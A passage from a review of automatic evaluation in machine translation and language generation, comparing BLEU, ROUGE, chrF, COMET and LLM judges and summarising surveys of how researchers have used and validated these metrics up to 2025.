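Lavie and colleagues estimated that a system needs a lead of 3.0 points in BLEU, 2.8 in chrF or 0.017 in COMET for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. Researchers commonly treat a lead of half a BLEU point as meaningful, but it may not even be statistically significant as a difference in BLEU, since significance required a lead of about 0.9 points.

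### Faults of the learned metrics

Some translation systems also use a metric after training, to pick one of many candidate translations for each sentence. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour such systems, and said that the human evaluation would replace it. If the same metric, or one trained on the same data, then judges the output, the score is not an independent measure of quality. Hardly anyone tunes modern systems for BLEU, so it now has the advantage of being more independent of them than COMET is.

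Language coverage is another weakness. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two varieties of Oshiwambo, a Bantu language of Namibia and Angola. COMET's training data includes no Oshiwambo, so the plan treats COMET scores as only suggestive. Its primary metric is chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, and its secondary metric is BLEU. Bantu languages build long words from many parts, so chrF++'s partial credit for nearly correct words is especially useful. AfriCOMET, a version of COMET for African languages, doesn't yet cover either variety.

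Even where COMET covers a language, its scores for that language may not be comparable with its scores for another. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, trace a bias in its scores for Indian languages to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces before the network processes it. Lavie and colleagues add that trained metrics tend to reproduce the patterns of quality in their training data. Such metrics are likely to give lower scores to translations into less common languages, regardless of how good each translation is.

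*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes more mundane problems. The score can change with the software version and the numerical precision of the computation. COMET also gives scores to empty translations and to translations in the wrong language, which should fail. Papers often don't say which COMET model they used. As a result, COMET scores from different papers can't safely be compared.

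These are good reasons to report COMET carefully, but weaker reasons to prefer BLEU, which also varies with how a program splits text into words and has its own blind spots. In 2025, some systems that were asked for Serbian in Cyrillic script answered in Latin script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified catastrophic translations, which a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used an F-score, which combines the share of catastrophic translations found with the share of flagged translations that were in fact catastrophic. For Serbian, a second human rater got 86%, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 about 74%, COMET 42% and BLEU 18%.

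### Doubts about LLM judges

LLM judges vary widely in quality. At WMT25, GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any other metric, while Mistral 7B, a small model with the same basic prompt, scored 0.527 and did far worse than BLEU. However, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* (2026) that even small open models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, can outperform traditional neural metrics at the system level. Their models mark errors and suggest corrections as well as giving a score. A paper therefore can't cite results for one combination of model and prompt as evidence that a different combination works.

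Results from one task don't carry over to another either. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets of human judgments. How closely the models agreed with people varied greatly with the property being judged, the expertise of the human judges and whether a human or a machine had written the text. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones would surely score higher on many of the datasets. But researchers would still need to check a model on the task at hand before using it as a judge, as Bavaresco and colleagues recommend.

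In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection. They use measurement theory from the social sciences to question four assumptions about LLM judges: that they can stand in for human judgment, evaluate capably, scale, and save money. One of their concerns is that agreement with human ratings is a poor test if those ratings were badly defined. This is a fair point, given the confusion over what "fluency" means, but it applies to every metric tested against those ratings, so it doesn't favour ROUGE over an LLM judge.

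Gao and colleagues offer a way round some of these doubts, which is to use metrics to reduce the amount of human rating needed and not to replace it. Suppose people rate two systems' outputs on 200 source texts, and a metric scores their outputs on those and 10,000 more. The simplest form of the estimate is:

estimated difference = (average metric difference on the unrated texts) + (average of human difference − metric difference on the rated texts)

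The second term corrects the metric's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the metric is badly biased. A better metric makes the estimate more precise. If the weight on the metric is adjustable and there are many more unrated texts than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences on the same texts. A metric with an r of 0.6 would save about 36% of the ratings, and one with an r of 0.3 about 9%.

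The amount of human work a metric saves is a practical measure of whether it is better. If BLEU saves 9% of the human work and an LLM judge saves 36%, a laboratory can decide whether the extra saving is worth the cost of running the judge.

### What follows for each task

For translation between well-covered languages, a strong LLM judge is now the best automatic metric, and researchers who rely on BLEU alone are using a worse tool than they need to. The case for replacing BLEU with COMET was good in 2022 but is doubtful now, particularly for systems tuned on learned metrics. Limited compute doesn't justify using BLEU, because chrF needs just as little and did better in both 2022 and 2025, though only by two or three points each year. For languages that learned metrics don't cover, chrF is often the sensible choice.

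In summarisation, the gain depends on which newer metric replaces ROUGE. Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval and other metrics with human ratings of news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.21 for ROUGE-2, 0.23 for BERTScore and 0.51 for G-Eval with GPT-4. Replacing ROUGE-2 with BERTScore would therefore have achieved almost nothing, while G-Eval was a big improvement. However, G-Eval appears to prefer machine-written summaries, which makes it risky for comparing them with human-written ones. These figures come from English news articles, so they are weak evidence of how well the metrics work on summaries of medical records or meetings.

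For text generated from data, such as weather forecasts and hotel descriptions, the evidence that the old metrics are poor is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. Reiter and Belz found no useful measure of content among the metrics they tested, and Novikova and colleagues' results varied from dataset to dataset. A researcher in this area can't simply adopt the metric that did best at WMT. The safest course is to have people rate a sample of the output and check any metric against their ratings.

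The evidence against lexical-overlap metrics is clearest in dialogue. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Chia-Wei Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared metrics such as BLEU with human judgments of replies. The correlation was very weak for Twitter conversations and absent for technical support conversations about Ubuntu. This is unsurprising because one remark can have many good replies. For chat assistants, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's judgments matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Since then, GPT-4 has been a much better option than BLEU for scoring English-language chat assistants.

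## What hand-annotated surveys found, up to 2023

Up to 2023, the best evidence of which metrics researchers used came from people who read published papers and recorded how each one evaluated its systems. Reading takes time, so the largest of these surveys covers only 769 papers. But a reader can tell whether a paper relied on BLEU alone, which is hard to learn from keyword searches or citation counts.

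### How widely researchers used BLEU and ROUGE

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, surveyed translation papers published from 2010 to 2020 at six conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including its annual meeting and EMNLP. They searched titles for "MT" or "translation" and kept the 769 papers that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded the automatic metrics and whether it used human evaluation, tested score differences for statistical significance, or copied scores from earlier work. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and its share stayed stable throughout the period.

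Sai and colleagues found that citations of metrics did not fall after major criticisms, but the growth of the field alone could explain this. In translation, at least, the stable percentages reported by Marie and colleagues rule out that explanation.

For other tasks, the evidence from the same years is less direct. In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance in natural language processing*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) used data from Papers with Code, a website where software and volunteers gathered published results into leaderboards, one for each benchmark dataset. They manually sorted the site's 812 metric names, many of them different spellings or variants of the same metric, into 187 metrics, but did not annotate the individual papers. As of July 2020, 491 datasets had results on metrics specific to language. Of these, 300 (61.1%) used BLEU and 114 (23.2%)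 used ROUGE. METEOR, a 2005 metric that also gives credit for synonyms, was fourth with 39.

The 61.1% is a share of datasets, each counted once however many papers used it, so it can't be compared with the 98.8% for translation papers. Leaderboards also favour old metrics, because a new entry needs a score on the same metric as the existing ones. Blagec and colleagues also checked data up to mid-2021, which they hadn't finished cleaning, and found the same pattern.

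*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* gives the fullest picture of NLG as a whole. For this survey, nine researchers coded 110 papers from 2023. They took all 36 main-track papers from INLG, a specialist NLG conference, and 74 from the ACL meeting, nearly all from its generation track. Eight of the papers evaluated no system, leaving 102. Summarisation was the most common task, with 23 papers, and only ten were about translation.

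The researchers recorded 634 uses of automatic metrics under 283 different names, which they grouped into 38 families. BLEU and ROUGE came first by a wide margin. These are the five largest families, with METEOR and BLEURT for comparison:

| Metric family | What it mostly measures | INLG | ACL | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap with a reference | 26 | 69 | 95 |
| ROUGE | Overlap with a reference | 27 | 65 | 92 |
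| N-gram diversity | Variety of wording | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| Style classifiers | Sentiment, topic or style | 5 | 37 | 42 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| METEOR | Overlap, with credit for synonyms | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| BLEURT | Predicted human rating | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The table counts uses of metrics, not papers. The BLEU family pools 14 variants, so a paper that reports BLEU-1, BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 separately can add four to the total. The family also includes Self-BLEU, which measures how repetitive a system's outputs are by comparing them with each other. ROUGE also has 14 variants, and if every paper that used it had reported ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, the 92 uses would come from only about 31 papers. The sample has 69 ACL papers and 69 uses of BLEU in them, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't mean that every ACL paper used BLEU.

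Six of the annotators independently coded the same four papers to test their consistency, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.59 on which metrics a paper used, or 0.34 on a stricter measure that gives less credit for partly matching lists. That is low for a seemingly easy question, though four papers are a small sample. Some of the disagreement was probably about naming, since one person might write "ROUGE" where another writes "ROUGE-1" and "ROUGE-L". That would affect the count of 283 names more than the order of the metric families. BLEU's lead of three uses over ROUGE is too small to be meaningful, but coding errors are unlikely to explain ROUGE's lead of 52 over BERTScore.

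Gkatzia and Mahamood, two of the nine researchers, had published a similar survey in 2015. In *A Snapshot of NLG Evaluation Practices 2005–2014*, they sorted 79 papers on complete NLG systems by type of evaluation, without counting individual metrics. Forty-two papers (53%) used "output quality measures", the type that includes BLEU and ROUGE, and 50 (63%) collected people's opinions of the text. The two annotators agreed well on the 22 papers they both coded, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82, though sorting papers into four broad types is easier than listing every metric.

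Output quality measures appeared in 44% of the 25 papers from 2005 to 2008 and 60% of the 30 papers from 2012 onwards, but with so few papers the rise was not statistically significant. The difference between conferences was significant, with 68% of papers at ACL and other general conferences using such measures, against 31% at specialist NLG conferences. By 2023 the specialists had apparently caught up, since BLEU and ROUGE made up a larger share of metric uses at INLG than at ACL. The two surveys counted different things, so this is only a hint that specialists came to rely on overlap metrics later than other researchers.

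### How often BLEU was the only evidence

If a paper uses only one metric and no human evaluation, its conclusion depends on that metric. Most translation papers were of this kind. Marie and colleagues found that 74.3% of the papers they surveyed relied on BLEU alone. For 2019 and 2020 the figure was 82.1%, which implies about 71% for the earlier years. Early in the decade, authors had more often supplemented BLEU with METEOR or with TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. The 82.1% applies only to 2019 and 2020, though Blagec and colleagues quote it as if it covered the whole sample.

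The coding rules make reliance on BLEU alone look slightly more common than it was. Marie and colleagues left out metrics that test one aspect of a translation, such as its pronouns, and human evaluations that looked only for specific types of error. A paper that reported BLEU and also had people check its pronouns would therefore count as relying on BLEU alone. These rules can't account for much of the total, though, because human evaluation of translations was rare. Kocmi (2022), citing the same survey in the lecture slides *MT Evaluation*, puts it at less than 10% of papers.

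Whether this was metric inertia depends on what alternatives researchers had. BLEURT and COMET both came out in 2020, too late for nearly all the papers in the sample. chrF had been available since 2015 and takes little compute, but its advantage over BLEU in later tests was only two or three points. A translation researcher in 2019 would have gained a little by switching to chrF, and probably much more by asking a few bilingual people to compare the systems. The more serious fault in these papers was basing scientific claims on BLEU alone.

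Blagec and colleagues also found that BLEU was used alone in 80.2% of cases, and ROUGE in nine of 24. It isn't clear what they counted as a case, since ROUGE has 24 cases here but 114 datasets in their main table. The BLEU figure is close to the one for translation papers, but only weakly supports it.

Papers in the 2023 sample, most of which were about other tasks, seem to have relied solely on an overlap metric less often. Authors mostly combined overlap metrics with other kinds. Of the 102 papers, 98 used automatic metrics, 59 used human evaluation and 53 used both. (These counts imply that 104 papers used at least one of the two, so at least one count is slightly off.) A paper that reports ROUGE, BERTScore and human ratings might base its claim on any of them, and the annotators did not record which.

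### What happened to the new metrics

Marie and colleagues counted at least 108 new translation metrics from the decade they surveyed. Researchers proposed 29 of them at ACL conferences and the rest in the yearly metrics contest at WMT. Of these metrics, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at an ACL conference other than the paper that introduced them. Only chrF and RIBES were used in more than two papers. RIBES is a 2010 metric designed for pairs of languages with very different word order.

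The 89% exaggerates how many good options researchers ignored. Marie and colleagues included every metric whose inventors claimed it was better than BLEU, but a metric that did well in a contest isn't necessarily practical to use or backed by maintained software. Metrics from 2020 had no time to catch on. The sample also leaves out papers published at WMT, where new metrics would probably find their first users. These reasons don't explain why few authors used chrF, which was five years old by the end of the period, easy to run and less sensitive than BLEU to how a program splits text into words.

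By 2023, researchers outside translation were taking up some newer metrics. BERTScore, released in 2019, did not appear in the leaderboard data of Blagec and colleagues, but it had 40 uses in the 2023 papers. Metrics with a trained component made up 28.4% of uses at INLG and 35.5% at ACL. Researchers were evidently willing to adopt new metrics, but they still used BLEU and ROUGE most often. This fits the later definition of metric inertia, a reluctance to discontinue old metrics, better than the earlier one, a reluctance to adopt new ones.

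Authors also kept inventing metrics. The 2023 papers introduced 76, but only eight had a name and were offered for others to use. Most of the eight measure factual correctness, which BLEU and ROUGE measure poorly. The other 68 may have suited their own papers, but without names they are unlikely to become standard.

Use of the old metrics also depended heavily on the task. Overlap metrics made up 75% of metric uses in question generation and 61.6% in generating text from data, but only 17.8% in feature-controlled generation, where a system must write text with a given feature, such as a sentiment or topic. Researchers working on feature-controlled generation had an obvious alternative, because a classifier can check whether a text is positive. Relying on overlap metrics is harder to defend in question generation, because they don't measure whether a question is answerable.

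Marie and colleagues promised to keep their annotations up to date online. Marie later wrote in a newsletter article, Kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, that BLEU was still the most used translation metric "by far" in 2022 and had also become popular for evaluating large language models. The article repeats the counts from 2021 without adding new ones. Two years later, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* described translation evaluation as having moved from string matching to trained metrics, with COMET the most widely used of these. Both descriptions could be accurate if translation researchers had added COMET to their tables and kept BLEU.

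### Significance tests and copied scores

If one system scores half a BLEU point higher than another, the difference may be an accident of which sentences were in the test set. A significance test estimates how likely that is. In the translation survey, such tests were most common in 2011, when 65% of papers reported one, and their use fell sharply from 2016. Most authors instead judged the difference by its size and called it "small", "large" or even "significant" without testing it.

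Over the same period, more authors began copying their rivals' scores from earlier papers. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. Copying saves the work of rebuilding another system, but it rules out a significance test, which needs that system's translations, not just its score. BLEU scores are also comparable only if they were computed in the same way. SacreBLEU, a program released in 2018, was meant to ensure this, but some authors who copied scores were still not using it in 2020.

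Copied scores often came from systems built under different conditions. Marie and colleagues found that 38.5% of papers from 2019 and 2020 claimed a better method after comparing systems that had not used exactly the same data. They left out doubtful cases, so they regard this as a minimum. Of the 218 papers from those two years, 38 (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores, did not use SacreBLEU and compared systems that used different data. Readers of these 38 papers could not tell whether the new methods had helped.

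Marie and colleagues also gave each paper up to four points for good practice, and the average fell over the decade. It recovered in the final year, when researchers were again debating metrics, as Jindřich Libovický notes in his Machine Translation Weekly blog post *The Incredibility of MT Evaluation* (2021), but one year is too short to establish a trend.

Libovický also points out that the survey covered only the papers, although many authors release their code, which often contains the missing details. Marie and colleagues recorded a "no" when a paper didn't mention something, so some papers without a reported significance test may have had one. They give no figures for agreement between annotators, and say only that most of the coding was straightforward. That seems fair for questions such as whether a paper mentions BLEU, but less so for the question about data, where they had to look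 up what the earlier papers had used. Missing details alone are unlikely to explain the fall in testing, since authors would have had to stop mentioning tests they were still running.

Poor reporting was still common in 2023. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* puts the share of papers that gave no implementation details, such as the program and settings used to compute the score, at 63.6% for BLEU and 62.6% for ROUGE. Elsewhere the paper describes nearly the same overall figures as shares of metric uses, so it's unclear whether these two are shares of papers. Agreement between annotators on this question was only about 0.45, and they reworded the question afterwards. However, 75% of the INLG papers and 70% of the ACL papers came with code, so readers could have recovered some of the missing details with some effort.

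### The reasons authors gave

Of these surveys, only the one of papers from 2023 recorded why authors said they had chosen a metric:

| Stated reason | Metric uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 486 | 76.9% |
| Following previous work | 65 | 10.3% |
| Another reason, such as measuring fluency or diversity | 76 | 12.0% |
| Agreement with human judgments | 5 | 0.8% |

Only five of more than 600 metric uses were justified by the metric's agreement with human judgments, the argument that matters most in meta-evaluation. About half of the metrics used without a stated reason were in papers that also had a human evaluation, so many authors could have checked this agreement themselves, but they did not.

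The annotators recorded the reasons in their own words, so they could not calculate how well they agreed on them. However, they would have had to miss a great many explanations to change the overall result. A more important limit is that the 76.9% covers all metrics, old and new. A paper that used BERTScore without explanation counted as much as one that used BLEU without explanation, so the figure does not show that authors justified BLEU less often than BERTScore.

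Authors may also have a good reason for choosing a metric and not write it down. Conference papers have page limits, and an author may think BLEU is so standard in translation papers that it needs no defence. Given the evidence against BLEU, that would be a mistake, but the author would still have thought about the choice.

Several researchers have suggested explanations for these findings. Marie and colleagues assumed that translation researchers wanted scores they could compare with earlier work, or found differences in BLEU easier to interpret. Gkatzia and Mahamood speculated that authors matched their evaluation to the audience at ACL conferences. Libovický, commenting on the translation survey, guessed that authors had imitated the influential early papers on neural translation, whose gains were so large that they needed little evaluation. All three are plausible, but counting metrics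 in published papers can't show which is right.

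## What machine-read surveys found, up to 2025

The largest manual survey covered 769 papers. In 2026, two groups published automated surveys of thousands of papers. Yang and colleagues used language models to answer questions about the papers, while Schmidtová and colleagues searched for keywords. Both found that the use of LLM judges was growing quickly, but their counts differ widely, and only one group found a decline in human evaluation. Yang and colleagues' yearly figures for BLEU show that many translation researchers had stopped using it by 2025.

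### Asking language models about 14,171 papers

Yang and colleagues collected the main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP, INLG and NAACL from 2020 to 2025. Three open models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, each processed the body of every paper and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the paper was about NLG, and whether it used automatic metrics, LLM judges or human evaluation to assess outputs. For each yes, the model had to quote a supporting passage and list details such as the names of the metrics.

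Yang and colleagues took the majority answer to each question and pooled the lists. A fourth model then checked the results against the paper and merged different spellings, so "bleu" and "BLEU-4" both counted as BLEU. The whole run cost about 50 dollars.

The majority vote left 8,665 NLG papers. Yang and colleagues then dropped 15 tasks, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, mostly because these involve no open-ended prose. They kept the 30 most common of the remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers. Of these, 26.1% dealt with dialogue, 25.4% with translation, 22.0% with summarisation and 13.9% with question answering.

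To measure the error rates, 11 researchers read 110 papers that the models had classed as NLG. Two people read each paper, and a third settled any disagreements. In the table, precision is the share of the models' yes answers that the researchers confirmed, and recall is the share of the researchers' yes answers that the models also gave.

| Question | Precision | Recall | Models agree with researchers | Two researchers agree |
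|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about NLG? | 0.78 | 0.98 | 77% | 82% |
| Automatic metrics? | 0.72 | 0.96 | 75% | 80% |
| LLM judge? | 0.84 | 1.00 | 95% | 89% |
| Human evaluation? | 0.75 | 1.00 | 90% | 92% |

The models missed almost nothing, but many of their yes answers were wrong. Taken at face value, a precision of 0.75 means that a quarter of the papers counted as having a human evaluation had none. The error in the final 3,334 papers is probably smaller, because most of the mistakes came from papers that the researchers did not consider NLG, and dropping the 15 tasks removed many of those. When the researchers and the models both classed a paper as NLG, their answers on whether it had a human evaluation matched 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues give no separate error rates for the final set.

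They also checked 120 papers that the models had rejected as not about NLG, and both readers agreed with the rejection in 117 cases. For 60 papers, annotators scored the models' lists from 1 (wrong) to 3 (a full match). The lists of automatic metrics averaged 2.69, so the counts of individual metrics should be roughly right.

### Searching for keywords back to 1952

Schmidtová and colleagues began with 85,792 papers. For the years up to 2022 they mostly used an existing collection from 215 venues, including workshops. For later years they covered only nine major venues, because processing so many PDFs is expensive. They kept papers that matched search terms for a generation task and mentioned evaluation, which left 24,291. More than half of these are about translation.

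They detected human evaluation from terms such as "Mechanical Turk" and "Likert", and automatic evaluation from the names of metrics. For LLM judges, they looked for a model's name followed by an evaluation verb, as in "GPT-4 evaluates". They had also tried extracting details with a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, but it missed too much, such as the number of annotators. That model is far smaller than the ones Yang and colleagues used, and counting annotators is harder than answering yes-or-no questions, so the two groups' results don't really conflict.

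Schmidtová and colleagues tested every search pattern on 100 sentences and tightened the patterns to avoid false matches. On 51 hand-annotated papers, the search had a recall of 82.4%. They describe their counts as a conservative lower bound. Their survey therefore tends to count too few papers, while Yang and colleagues' survey tends to count too many.

The keyword search covers enough years to show that routine evaluation is recent. In the five-year periods before 1990, between 38% and 83% of papers had no evaluation, and that share fell below 20% only after 2005. From 2020 to 2025, about 55% of papers used only automatic evaluation, and over 30% combined it with human evaluation. Only 2–3% used human evaluation alone, so even researchers who collect human judgments nearly always report automatic scores too. Schmidtová and colleagues report automatic metrics only as a group, so their survey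 can't show whether BLEU is becoming less common.

### BLEU and COMET in translation papers

In Yang and colleagues' sample, the share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. COMET reached 39.0% in 2025 and had been the second most used translation metric since 2022. xCOMET, a later relative of COMET, was used in no papers in 2023 and 18 in 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey's first version. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that translation "remains locked into n-gram metrics". They gave BLEU's share only for the whole period, 87.4%, which can't show whether use is falling. The October version drops the phrase, but it gives the yearly shares only in an appendix, and its main text still describes "deep-seated inertia" in translation.

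The October version also gives BLEU's share over all six years as 81.5%. The 87.4% figure apparently covers only papers that deal with translation alone. If the share had fallen steadily from 88.6% to 61.8%, the average would be about 75%, below the actual 81.5%, so most of the fall probably came late in the period. COMET's use was growing at the same time.

By 2025, about 38% of translation papers did not use BLEU. Most of these probably don't fit the October definition of metric inertia, though some may have used chrF instead. The other 62% used BLEU, but not necessarily as their main evidence, so they may or may not fit the definition.

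The published shares also don't show how many papers reported both metrics. BLEU's 61.8% and COMET's 39.0% add up to just over 100%, so anywhere from about 1% to 39% of papers could have reported both. According to the October abstract, newer metrics typically appear alongside the old ones. If nearly every paper with COMET also had BLEU, more than a third of translation papers in 2025 would have reported neither.

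Hand counts give higher figures for BLEU. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) reports BLEU in 341 of 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023 (98.8%) and COMET in 36 (10.4%). Marie and colleagues had found the same share for BLEU in papers from 2010 to 2020.

The gap probably comes from the choice of papers. Marie and colleagues kept only papers that compared translation systems, and the 2024 count came from a search of titles for several terms, including "BLEU". Yang and colleagues counted every paper that had translation among its tasks. This could include a paper that tests a general language model on ten tasks and reports accuracy for all of them. If such papers became more common, BLEU's share would fall even if translation specialists changed nothing.

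That could explain part of the 27-point fall, but not the growth of COMET, which hardly anyone would use except to evaluate translation. The samples differ, but COMET's rise from about 10% in 2020–2023 to 39% in 2025 is too large to be explained by how the papers were chosen. Translation evaluation was changing, so "locked into" was the wrong description.

### Old metrics in other tasks

The figures for other tasks are less detailed. Over the six years, BLEU was 2.63 times as common in translation papers as in the rest of the sample, which implies that about 31% of the other papers used it. Summarisation papers were about half as likely to use BLEU as papers on other tasks. Dialogue papers were about as likely to use it as the rest, and BLEU is still the most frequent automatic metric in dialogue.

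Dialogue is also the task for which the evidence against BLEU is clearest. BLEU's continued lead there looks more like inertia than its use in translation, where it suits at least some purposes. But Yang and colleagues don't give a yearly share for dialogue, and in a field that uses many metrics, one can rank first without appearing in most papers.

In summarisation, ROUGE is the most used metric, followed by BERTScore. Yang and colleagues give ROUGE's rank but not its share in each year, so it isn't clear whether its use has fallen as BLEU's has in translation. Their total counts are 2,384 for BLEU, 1,838 for ROUGE and 886 for BERTScore, apparently for the wider set of NLG papers before they dropped the 15 tasks. BERTScore was therefore about half as common as ROUGE, a ratio similar to that in the hand-coded survey of papers from 2023.

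Metrics designed to check a summary's facts or its consistency with the source were rare. SummaC appeared in 28 papers, UniEval in 23, QAFactEval in 12 and MiniCheck in seven. Together they appeared in at most 70 papers, while the sample has 734 on summarisation. MiniCheck is recent, but the other three date from 2022.

Question answering has its own old metric, exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Of the 462 question-answering papers, 136 (29.4%) used it, and its share in 2025 was 27.1%, so it has hardly declined. In January, Yang and colleagues wrote that evaluation in question answering was "almost entirely based on string matching". The 27% share doesn't support that claim by itself, but accuracy and F1 are also common in this task and often involve comparing strings.

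Exact match is reasonable when the answer is a year or a name and the system must output only that. It marks a correct answer wrong when a chatbot says "The capital is Canberra" and the reference is "Canberra". Counting the papers that use exact match doesn't separate these cases. Almost the same number of question-answering papers, 137, used an LLM judge, which can accept both answers.

### The spread of LLM judges

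Fewer than 1% of the papers in Yang and colleagues' sample used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation. Dialogue researchers were among the early adopters, while translation researchers hardly used LLM judges until 2025. Over the six years, 679 papers used an LLM judge.

An LLM judge can be excellent at one task and poor at another, so it matters whether authors check their judge against human evaluation. Yang and colleagues found that 433 of the 679 papers also had a human evaluation, and that 254 of those explicitly compared the two results. Schmidtová and colleagues found judges in 19 papers from 2023, 109 from 2024 and 224 from 2025. They also recorded which of these papers mentioned human evaluation and a check of the judge. The table gives the share of judge papers in each group.

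| What papers with an LLM judge reported | Yang and colleagues | Schmidtová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No human evaluation | 36.2% | 38.6% |
| Human evaluation, but no check of the judge | 26.4% | 8.5% |
| Human evaluation and a check of the judge | 37.4% | 52.9% |

The two surveys agree closely on the first row, although they used different methods and found very different numbers of papers. They differ on the other two rows because they defined a check differently. Schmidtová and colleagues counted any mention of validating the judge or looking over its output by hand, while Yang and colleagues required an explicit comparison between the judge's results and people's. The stricter definition is more useful, since readers can learn little about how good the judge is from a statement like "we manually inspected some of the scores".

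Many of the missing comparisons would have been easy to make. Of the 179 papers that used both human evaluation and the judge but didn't compare the results, 76.3% had used both to assess at least one of the same quality criteria.

### How well the checked judges agreed with people

Yang and colleagues also collected the agreement figures that papers reported. They first had a language model extract them, but it found an average of 4.3 figures per paper, while human readers found 13.9, mainly because converting the PDFs to text had destroyed many of the tables. The model also picked up a disproportionate number of figures for overall quality. They therefore used 70 papers that people had read for the October version.

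In those papers, the median correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence it was near or below 0.4, and results varied widely between papers. Judges also agreed poorly with people about how useful a text was for its task. The January version, which relied on the model's extraction, had reported average correlations of 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality, depending on the statistic, and 0.35 for fluency.

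A judge can be good at recognising fluent text and still correlate weakly with human ratings of fluency. Recent systems nearly always write fluently, and if people give almost every text a 4 or a 5, much of the remaining variation is noise. This explanation applies less to coherence and hardly at all to usefulness, on which texts still differ a lot. The judges in these papers were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

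### Whether the unchecked judge is a new default

In 2025, 46% of the papers in Yang and colleagues' sample used a judge and 16% compared one with human evaluation, so about 30% used a judge without reporting a comparison. Schmidtová and colleagues found that only 5.5% of 2025 papers used a judge and no human evaluation at all.

Some evidence suggests that checks of LLM judges against human ratings are not keeping up with the judges' use. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied human evaluation in papers on generating longer texts, excluding translation. The share of papers that had both people and an LLM judge rate the same qualities rose from 4% at EMNLP 2023 to 30% at EMNLP 2024, then fell to 12% at EMNLP 2025. GPT-4o-mini did the labelling for these figures, so labelling errors may explain part of the swing.

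Mei and colleagues also read 284 papers by hand and found that only about half included the instructions given to human evaluators, and 46% reported how well the evaluators agreed. Human evaluation is a less useful check when readers can't tell how it was done.

Schmidtová and colleagues compare the use of unchecked LLM judges to the early, widespread adoption of BLEU without enough validation. The comparison fits best where authors rely on a judge because it worked elsewhere. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) covers 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work or for languages with little data. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did not test it.

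A paper that tested its judge in "at least one language" may have left other languages untested. In one of the 23 papers, researchers built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight that did no test, one used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's range of languages. In another, researchers translated an English test set into Arabic and kept the same judge, though they had evidence of its reliability only in English. Reusing a judge in a new language on that basis is much like using BLEU for chatbots because it worked for translation.

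But using an LLM judge without checking it differs from using BLEU out of inertia. Reiter, in *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, calls carefully used LLM judges "much better than BLEU", and for many tasks the evidence supports this. A dialogue researcher who replaces BLEU with an unchecked judge has probably improved the evaluation, but by an unknown amount.

Some unchecked judges are also less of a problem than they look, because repeating a test adds little if another group has already tested the same model and prompt on the same task and language. In their checklist, Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how a judge does on a public benchmark where a suitable one exists. But they looked for comparisons only in papers that had their own human evaluation, so a paper that followed this advice but had no human evaluation would count as unchecked.

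Inertia could develop if researchers settled on one LLM judge and kept it after better ones came out. In the multilingual survey, 26 of the 33 papers used a GPT model as a judge, and ten used only GPT models. Researchers would have the same reason to keep an old GPT-4 judge that they now have to keep BLEU, because they would need it to compare new results with earlier scores. Papers up to 2025 are too early to show this, because LLM judges had been in wide use for only about two years.

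### Why the two surveys count judges so differently

The surveys differ in the papers they cover as well as in method:

| | Yang and colleagues | Schmidtová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2020–2025 | 1952–2025 |
| Venues | Four conferences | 215 up to 2022, then nine |
| Papers analysed | 3,334 | 24,291 |
| Share on translation | 25% | Over half |
| Detection | Language models answer questions | Keyword patterns |
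| Human evaluation | 51% in 2020, 43% in 2025 | 34–42% every year since 2018 |
| LLM judges in 2025 | 46% of papers | 224 papers, roughly 12–14% |

The last percentage is an estimate. Schmidtová and colleagues found human evaluation in just over 650 papers from 2025. If those were between 34% and 42% of their 2025 papers, they had about 1,550 to 1,900 in total.

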